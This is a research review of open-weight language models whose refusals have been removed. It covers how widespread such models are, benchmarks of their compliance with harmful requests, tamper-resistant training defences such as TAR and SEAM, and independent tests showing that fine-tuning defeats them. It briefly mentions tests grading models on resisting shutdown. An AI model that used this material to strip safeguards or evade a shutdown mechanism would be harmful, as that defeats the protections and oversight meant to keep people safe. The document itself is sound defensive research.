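Researchers have counted models with their safeguards removed in several ways. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words used to advertise a model without safeguards. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, also searched by keyword, then used an AI model to sort the results into altered models, repackaged copies and false matches. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how models and training data derived from one another to identify altered models whose descriptions did not mention missing safeguards. The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) gave the number of models that Hugging Face listed as altered by one popular technique.

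| Count | Period | Result | Main limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to 9 September 2025 | 8,608 repositories with 43.1 million downloads | Misses models without the usual keywords; no download figures for 837 repositories |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies | Misses private copies and other model-sharing sites; no human check of the AI's sorting |
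| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 models without safeguards | Covers only Hugging Face; includes models that never had safeguards |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 models, against about 600 in 2024 | Misses models altered in other ways |

These four results can't be added together, because they use different definitions and the same model may appear in all of them. The most popular model in the count by Lin and colleagues, with over 19 million downloads, is an early Mistral model that its developer released without any moderation, so nobody had to remove a safeguard from it. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which may also have picked up models that people had altered for entertainment rather than to remove refusals.

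Downloads are an even rougher measure of use. Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of people who download a model, and someone who starts it on a new cloud machine each day may add to the count every time. But a person can also download a model once and share it with many others, or use it for years. Sokhansanj's total of 43.1 million downloads is close to the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The altered models made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on the site.

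The practice has grown quickly since then. Garcia and colleagues found that people produced about 89 altered models a month in the 22 months before a program that automated the work appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts making such models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The program's developer told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, though these are his own figures.

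Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each altered model, many of them small enough to run on consumer hardware. Three accounts made 52% of these copies, so closing a few accounts could remove a large share of them from Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removals as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

Removing a model from one site is less effective once it has spread to others. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had also appeared on at least one of five other platforms. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to generate malicious code or gain unauthorised access to computers, but it's unclear how they apply to a general-purpose model that never refuses a request. In October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive hacking. A month later,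 Stokel-Walker found another altered version by the same maker still on the site.

Security researchers may legitimately need a model without refusals to write attack code for a test, and police may use one to simulate a terrorist plot. Garcia and colleagues examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. They classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Developers' licences seem to have done little to prevent misuse. Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5% of the models behind a set of commercial and other web applications were being used in breach of their licences.

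### Do altered models really stop refusing?

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts about subjects such as crime and election disinformation. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion. An AI model graded the answers, and its compliance grades matched a human's in 99.7% of 300 sampled cases.

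In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published pilot results from its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tests whether models will help with terrorism. The organisation listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. It graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each prompt was a single text message, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. The testers worded each request three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a question from a researcher.

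Two of the open-weight models were copies that third parties had altered to remove the safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of the answers were full refusals. If every model received the same number of prompts, the 25 unaltered models fully refused about 61% of the time. Two altered models are too few to estimate an average, but the difference is consistent with Sokhansanj's larger sample.

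The benchmark also shows that the unaltered models' refusals were weak. In 15% of all answers, the model warned that a request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Many people with harmful intentions could get help from an unaltered model by lying about why they wanted it. Altering the model removes the need to lie and also works on requests that it would otherwise refuse whatever the stated purpose.

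A model that complies with a harmful request may still give a wrong answer or repeat something that is easy to find online. Tech Against Terrorism compared the answers with ordinary web search results and judged that around a third gave real additional help towards making a weapon or planning an attack. This result is more worrying than a high compliance rate alone, but it depends on the model's abilities as well as on whether it refuses.

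### When does a missing refusal matter?

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses the term "safety gap" for the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The gap is small if the model has little dangerous capability. A developer that has tested what such a model can do without its refusals can therefore argue that releasing the weights is reasonably safe, even though the refusals can be removed.

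OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss in August 2025, based on its worst-case test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one version of the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, giving it access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

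Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that was below the company's "High" threshold for biological and cyber risk. It was slightly better than other open-weight models at some biological tasks but did not substantially advance the capabilities of open-weight models. OpenAI reports that on most of its biological tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The company's safety advisers reviewed the work before the release.

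OpenAI's test under malicious fine-tuning is much better evidence than a test of the model with its refusals intact, because it measures the kind of model a capable attacker would have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such testing as necessary for assessing the worst case for an open-weight model. The main weakness is that OpenAI tested its own product and set its own threshold. An attacker might also improve the model later with methods that didn't exist in 2025.

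The comparison with other open-weight models is less reassuring. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single release failing the test. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, as long as the developer doesn't raise it.

OpenAI's conclusion also applies only to gpt-oss. A year later, GLM-5.3 was far closer to the most capable closed models, at least in hacking. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from public release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%, Mythos Preview at 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor at none. According to Stokel-Walker, when the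 testers removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

So far this doesn't seem to have led to a publicly known disaster. On 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used if it ran on the attacker's own computer. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same capabilities can also help defenders find and fix flaws.

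The evidence of harm is clearer for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This requires a much more ordinary capability than attacking a browser does, so testing only for catastrophic capabilities could miss it.

### What do developers ship?

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce AI risks, compared the release practices of eight leading developers. Anthropic had not released any weights. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had released weights for some models but kept their most capable ones closed, while Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their leading models. None of the seven that released weights included tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to keep working when someone who has the weights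 changes the model.

There's little sign that this has changed. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that the company had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and Anthropic's tests suggest that they are easy to get past.

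Other developers emphasise testing before release. Google told the Financial Times that the removal of refusals was "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said the company doesn't release versions it considers a catastrophic risk unless it can reduce the danger sufficiently. These policies may prevent a dangerous release, but they don't make the safeguards on a released model harder to remove.

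Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. It knew of no major open-weight release for which a developer had done so. OpenAI came close with gpt-oss, but it measured how dangerous the model could become rather than how much effort it took to remove the model's refusals.

An outside team led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, also examined 21 popular open-weight models. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the team could tamper with all of them, and even the best protections currently available had weaknesses.

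## Can training make a safeguard resist later changes to the weights?

Anyone who has the weights can easily train away a model's ordinary refusals, partly because nobody designed them to withstand further training. For several years, researchers have looked for ways to prepare a model so that this later training fails. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen such methods, most from 2025 or later, and finds two strategies among them.

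Someone who removes a safeguard usually wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent. An anchoring defence tries to stop the model from learning to comply, however much harmful material the holder trains it on. A self-destruction defence lets the model learn to comply but makes its general ability collapse in the process.

Both strategies depend on how training works. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a set of example texts. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Someone who fine-tunes a model on harmful answers is lowering its loss on those answers. Anchoring aims to keep that loss high throughout fine-tuning. Self-destruction lets it fall but is meant to make the loss on ordinary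 tasks rise at the same time.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes an anchoring method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. To restrict knowledge about biological weapons, for example, they train the model until its internal activity is close to random noise when it processes text on the subject.

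The developer then rehearses the attack. They take the current weights, run a short harmful fine-tuning attack on them, check how well it worked, and adjust the original weights so that the next attack will work less well. They repeat this hundreds of times. In symbols, with θ standing for the weights, they look for the θ that minimises

a · E[T(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over all the kinds of attack simulated. T is low if the model is still safe after the attack. R is low if, before any attack, the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text has barely changed. The numbers a and b set how much the developer prioritizes safety and ability, respectively.

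The choice of T mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa's team trained the model to make the harmful loss as high as possible after the attack, it learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few steps, and the loss soon fell again. For hazardous knowledge, they switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next words and is highest when the model is guessing at random. Training for high entropy kept the harmful loss high throughout the simulated attack.

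The tests of TAR used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Blind guessing scores 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions, and TAR reduced this to 28.1%. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the average score was 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best rival method. Scores on the chemical weapons and hacking questions were even lower after the attacks, at under 29%. TAR also reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

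TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with the TAR model and 72.5% with the ordinary Llama 3 model. The TAR model was also worse at conversation, scoring 6.3 on a test where the original scored 8.1.

A useful defence must still allow legitimate fine-tuning, and early results were encouraging. Further training on economics texts raised the biosecurity-restricted model's economics score by 5 points and restored very little hazardous knowledge. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that well-meaning users could end up with a poor model if their data happened to include text on a restricted subject.

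### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, present a self-destruction method called SEAM. Let h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM minimises

U(θ) + α · F(θ) + β · cos(h, b)

U falls as the harmful loss rises, so minimising U moves the model further from the low harmful loss an attacker wants. F is the loss on examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. α and β again set the balance between the terms.

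The cosine term is the trap. Suppose a holder moves the weights by −s·h, a small step that lowers the harmful loss. The loss on ordinary text then changes by approximately

−s · |h| · |b| · cos(h, b)

where |h| and |b| are the lengths of the gradients. If the cosine is close to −1, this change is positive, so each step towards harmful answers makes the ordinary answers worse. When Wang's team left the cosine term out, harmful fine-tuning no longer damaged the model's general ability, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse.

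SEAM barely reduced the model's general ability before an attack. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights averaged 50.8% on four general tests with SEAM and 51.6% without it. To test SEAM on unfamiliar material, Wang's team trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked it with seven others. In the four strongest of five attacks, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to between 77% and 80%, while its general ability hardly changed. The SEAM model's harmfulness score never exceeded 1.5% in those four attacks, and its general ability fell further as the attacks grew stronger, down to 26.6%.

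The mildest attack did better, raising the SEAM model's harmfulness to 11.7% and leaving its ability at 49.7%. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised once its harmfulness passes 10% with ability still above 30%, so this attack narrowly succeeded, although the undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1%. They also tried a few attacks that adapted to the defence, but left a fuller search to future work. They haven't shown that SEAM works on very large models either.

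Researchers found that a ruined model was extremely hard to repair. But an attacker ruins only a working copy, and can start again from the original download on their disk. Self-destruction therefore wastes some of the attacker's time and computing, but it can't take the model away from them.

### What attacker does each defence expect?

TAR and SEAM both add a stand-in for the future attacker to an ordinary training loss. According to Zloczower and colleagues, all fifteen defences do this in one or more of four ways. In the table, A is the ordinary loss, which is low if the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. C is the loss on general tasks alone, H is the harmful loss, and α, β and λ are again weightings.

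| Template | What the developer minimises | Attacker it expects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable basin | The highest value of A(θ + δ) for any small change δ, plus λ · C(θ) | Someone who changes the model only slightly | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | A(θ) − β · H(θ) + α · N(θ), where N is low if harmful text produces only noise inside the model | Someone who relies on the harmful features present at release | RepNoise |
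| Look-ahead | A(θ) + λ · P(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack and P penalises a bad outcome | Someone who attacks much as the simulation did | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | A(θ) + K(θ), where K ties harmful learning to a loss of general ability | Someone whose training pulls the weights the way the developer's harmful examples did | SEAM, SDD |

A stable basin protects the model against weight changes up to a certain size. Each fine-tuning step is small, but enough of them together move the weights out of the protected region. Information removal deletes features the model has at release but does not stop later training from building new ones.

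Look-ahead defences can serve either strategy. TAR trains the model so that simulated attacks fail, whereas CTRAP trains it so that they leave it printing a fixed error message in reply to ordinary questions. Henderson and colleagues' method in *Self-Destructing Models* also simulates attacks, but despite the paper's title it is an anchoring defence, because it is meant to keep the harmful loss high.

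TAR's experiments show how much a look-ahead defence depends on the attacks simulated during training. Resistance lasted longer when the simulated attacks were longer. After one kind of attack, the model scored 58.7% on the biosecurity questions if Tamirisa's team had left that attack out of the simulations, and 29.7% if they had included it. A developer can fix this kind of weakness only if they learn of it before release.

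Coupling traps such as SEAM have a similar limit. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients on harmful and ordinary data oppose each other at the released weights. Both gradients change as soon as the weights change, and nothing keeps them opposed after release.

A developer could respond by training against longer simulated attacks, but whoever holds the weights chooses how long to fine-tune after seeing the finished model. The defense also requires far more training than the attacks it resists. TAR used 750 rounds of simulated attacks with 64 steps each, or 48,000 steps in all, to gain steady resistance to about 500 steps of real fine-tuning.

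### Repeating the original tests

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and Google, tested this claim and a similar one for RepNoise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The researchers used the models and code published by the developers of both methods and repeated each attack five times, changing only the random order of the training examples.

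This was enough to break both defences. Qi's team repeated three attacks on TAR, two of which the original paper had reported as complete failures. In all three, the attacker's most successful run out of five raised the model's biosecurity score above 60%, close to its score before TAR. In some tests of RepNoise, the worst runs were almost as harmful as runs on the undefended model. The developers' published results fell within the range that Qi's team found, so they were genuine but came from lucky runs.

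An average over many attacks hides this problem. The original TAR paper reported the mean over 28 attacks, and in the biosecurity tests 20 of these were variations on one method with the same data. But someone who has the weights can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If a defence stopped an attack four times out of five, and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one success.

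Qi and colleagues also found that TAR and RepNoise had hidden knowledge more than removed it. The first TAR model scored near 25% on the biosecurity questions in their standard format, but above 45% when the testers changed only the formatting and read its full answers. Training on harmless material brought back much of what both methods were meant to erase. An updated TAR model no longer had the formatting weakness, but was too reluctant to answer innocent questions about biology.

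Tamirisa's team accepted much of this. They traced the difference in results to a software library that had overridden their random settings, so their tests reused data orderings from the defence's training. After they fixed the error, resistance still varied from run to run at 1,000 steps but was consistent at 500. In the current version of the paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and acknowledge that a determined adversary can eventually bypass the defence.

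Qi's team accepts that such defences may still make attacks harder. It wants developers to say exactly which attacker a defence can withstand, as safe makers do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has resisted an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can never be opened.

The same gap between developers' claims and outside tests appears across the field. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers test the defences, the best result is several hundred steps. These numbers are not directly comparable, because one step normally uses several examples. At ten examples a step, for instance, 10,000 examples would be 1,000 steps, so the real gap may be much smaller than it looks. For TAR, however, the claim and the outside result use the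 same units, and the outside result was a tenth of the claim.

Casper's team suggests training defences against a wider variety of attacks, training them for longer, or borrowing ideas from data filtering, which has held up better. The team also says there may be fundamental limits to what any method can do once a model has learned something.

### What happens if the attacker trains for longer?

Qi's team mostly varied the details of an attack, while Zloczower and colleagues kept them fixed and ran the attack for longer. They applied six defences, including Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP and SDD, to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then put every defended model through the same harmful fine-tuning at three settings, for a total of 72 runs, and fine-tuned undefended copies in the same way for comparison.

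Each run went through its training data three times, and the team tested the model at 21 points during the run. An AI judge scored, from 0 to 1, how useful the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts would be to the person asking. The team tracked general ability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaging 0.372. On Llama 3.1, at the setting that changed the weights fastest, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model, so after three passes the defences had made almost no difference. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model, which suggests that many of the defences didn't delay the increase much either.

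Some runs went better for the defender. The table shows four results from the same fast setting.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

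Vaccine failed completely here, because the attacker ended up with a more harmful and more capable model. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse, but the attacker's model lost only about an eighth of its ability. With VAA on Qwen3, the fine-tuning destroyed almost half of the model's ability, which came much closer to denying the attacker a useful model.

VAA on Zephyr is the only defence that clearly held, and it held at all three settings. However, the defended model started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. A developer would have lost more than a third of the model's measured ability before release, which few would accept for a commercial product. An even longer attack might also have broken the defence.

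The experiment has other limits. The team ran each attack with only one random ordering of the data, and Qi's results show how much the ordering can matter. The team tested no information-removal method, and the six defences did not include TAR or SEAM. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about SEAM, and the main evidence for it still comes from its developers.

### Searching for the worst case

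*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights. Two of the nine were fine-tuning on harmless data, which shows what a careless user might do by accident. For each combination of model and tampering, an automated search made 40 attempts to find the most damaging attack. The team then took the most harmful result in which the model had lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

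This limit on lost ability keeps the results realistic. Without it, one model looked very harmful, but its score on the general test had dropped from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers would probably have been of little use.

Even with the limit, worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for all 21 models. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, two larger models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached 0.88 and 0.93, so there was no sign that size alone offered protection.

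Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. TAR reduced worst-case harmfulness the most, by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of this drop came from wrong answers, and some came from failing to give answers in the requested format.

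Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models. None withstood every attack while preserving the model's ability, though some worked against a deliberately weakened attack. For example, after the team tuned Booster against that attack, it cut harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it was largely ineffective against the full-strength version. This is what one would expect if a defence protects only against the attacker its developer had in mind.

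Another way to compare defences is to score them over the whole course of an attack, as Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) do in *TamperTest*. They define safety as the share of hazardous biology questions that a model gets wrong, and capability as its average accuracy on three general tests. Their score multiplies the two at each moment t and adds up the results over an attack of T steps:

score = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

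The score multiplies safety by capability, so a model that is safe only because it can't do anything scores close to zero. TAR came last of eleven models, behind several that had no special defence. Its average safety during the attack was 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144.

Whether such a collapse counts as a failure depends on when it happens. Tamirisa's team reasonably argues that preserving a model's abilities during tampering is the attacker's problem. For a shutdown mechanism, a collapse under tampering might even be desirable. But the *TamperBench* results show that TAR damaged the model before anyone tampered with it, so legitimate users would get a damaged model too.

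More recent work gives little reason for optimism. *INSEP* (November 2026), which is mainly about protecting refusals from a different kind of tampering, also tested brief harmful fine-tuning on a small Llama model. Afterwards, every defended model scored within 0.07 of the undefended model on harmfulness. The paper leaves harmful fine-tuning out of its main comparison because the test couldn't distinguish good defences from bad ones. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that tampering without further training also greatly increased harmful responses, even in a model with a self-destructive safeguard.

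These experiments show that a developer can't currently release a capable model and rely on its training to keep a refusal in place. Ruling out a better defence would take a proof, which experiments can't provide.

### Would a trained-in shutdown response do any better?

These tests concern refusals and hazardous knowledge. A trained-in shutdown response would be a different behaviour, in which the model stops giving useful output under some condition, such as a message from the developer or the lack of a valid code. A literature search found no published test of whether such a response survives tampering, so for now its durability has to be inferred from its similarity to a refusal.

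A shutdown response is closely similar to a refusal. Both are learned behaviours that leave the model's underlying abilities in place. The developer has to finish training either one before release, and whoever holds the weights can then train the model for as long as they like. There is no obvious reason why a shutdown response would be harder to remove than a refusal, and there are several reasons to think it might be easier.

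One reason is that self-destruction relies on attackers wanting to do different training from legitimate users. SEAM can make the gradients from harmful and ordinary answers oppose each other because the answers are different kinds of text. But someone who wants to undo a shutdown response is trying to restore ordinary answers. In SEAM's terms, h would come from ordinary answers that the model should withhold after a shutdown, and b from ordinary answers that it gives the rest of the time. These two gradients would probably point in similar directions, with a cosine closer to 1 than to −1. A developer who forced them to oppose each other could easily make the model impossible to fine-tune, even for legitimate purposes.

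TAR would face much the same difficulty. It keeps a model's performance low on one restricted subject and high on everything else, whereas a shutdown response has to restrict every subject. TAR would also lose any protection it gets from hazardous data being scarce, because good answers to everyday questions are easy to find and use as training data.

Many more skilled people would also have a reason to remove a shutdown response than to remove a safeguard against helping with weapons. Few people who download a model want help with a weapon, but nearly all of them want the model to keep working, including businesses that have built products on it.

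Training is more promising when the weights are held by a customer who intends to cooperate. In the *TamperBench* tests, even innocent fine-tuning weakened refusals, so a customer could weaken a shutdown response by accident. One defence, CRL, reduced average harmfulness after innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. If a similar method worked for shutdown responses, it could help prevent accidental removal by a hospital or government agency that had agreed to keep the mechanism.

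A convincing test would train a shutdown response into a capable model, give the weights to an outside team, and report how much of the model's normal ability the team recovered and at what cost. Two related papers from 2026 look instead at what a model writes about being switched off. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test that grades fine-tuned models on whether they resist a shutdown mentioned in the user's message, for example by trying to delay or reverse it. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tries to change how a very small model responds to the subject by adjusting its internal activity. A model may write that it has no objection to being switched off, but this doesn't give anyone other than the holder of the weights a way to do it.

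## Does leaving knowledge out of a model last longer than a refusal or a switch?

A refusal or a trained shutdown response leaves a model's abilities in place, so someone who tampers with the weights only has to disable that response. A developer can instead remove texts about a subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Whoever holds the weights then has to teach the model the subject, which takes more computing and, more importantly, a good collection of texts.

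### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute published the main test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance*, in August 2025. They wanted a model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

They filtered the training data in two stages to save computing. First, a simple program searched each document for terms that an AI model had picked out of about 24,000 documents on the subject. Around 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then picked out which of the rest to discard. Even the version of this process that used the most computing took only 0.83% as much as training the model.

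The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The "strong filter" discarded every document with two or more of the terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the main training data. The "weak filter" worked the same way in the main stage of training but used the classifier in a shorter final stage.

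The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original set just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version that scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

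| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Weapons-related biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Filtering brought the model down to roughly the level of guessing on the harder version, but removed only about half of its advantage over guessing on the easier one. General ability hardly changed. However, these models were weak for their size, because the team stopped training them once they could answer about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

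### How much text brings the knowledge back?

The team then fine-tuned the models on texts about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the defences added after pretraining. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model for innocent reasons is therefore unlikely to remove the safeguard by accident.

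The 305 million tokens are a tiny share of the original training data:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or 0.055%

This is about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the ratio of removal cost to training cost would also be about 1/1,800, or 0.0006, excluding the cost of data.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing, and that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering for less than $100. It assumes that recovering the lost performance takes roughly 10,000 steps, whereas *Deep Ignorance* claims only that the models resisted fine-tuning up to 10,000 steps.

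Most of the protection therefore has to come from the difficulty of getting the data. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that dangerous texts might be harder to collect than the fairly harmless ones in its tests, but nobody has measured how good the data has to be. The paper also tested whether adding false information about biological threats to the training data would make the subject harder to relearn. This didn't clearly help, and sometimes raised the model's score.

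### Did the result survive independent tests?

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the strong-filter model alongside nine other defences. In the harshest of five settings, the filtered model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio after an average of 126 steps. The other defences lasted between 20 and 66 steps, so filtering still did best, but by far less than the original result suggests. In a milder setting, the filtered model had reached only 47.6% when the test ended at 510 steps.

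This comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. The other defences used a different underlying model, which may have been easier to retrain. The filtered model also started at 40.8%, which suggests the test included questions that *Deep Ignorance* had dropped as too easy to guess, so some of the improvement may have come from getting better at multiple-choice tests rather than from recovering the knowledge. Still, someone who wants the knowledge back can choose the harshest setting, so 126 steps is a better guide to the protection than 510.

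Maiwald's team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences instead of words, and developers usually release their weights. The team trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. The team concludes that filtering was moderately effective but "not durable" against someone with a modest budget and the relevant data.

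### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Because a dangerous passage can appear in an otherwise harmless document, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one 30th of the computing. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, because larger unfiltered models learned more medicine while filtered ones had little to learn it from.

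It is less clear whether larger models are also harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less medical text to catch up, as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. None of these models had more than 3 billion weights, so the results are a poor guide to models with hundreds of billions.

Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) reported a much less encouraging figure in *DETER*. They removed the documents most related to medicine from the training data of a model with about 1 billion weights. The model then needed fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how medical papers are written rather than from learning medicine.

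Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defence. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. This raised the amount of text needed about 20-fold, to 2.09 million tokens, with little loss of general ability. They acknowledge that both amounts are small.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also depends on labelling the data correctly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to reduce this dependence by setting aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, biology. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, only the weights in that part could change. After training, the team set those weights to zero.

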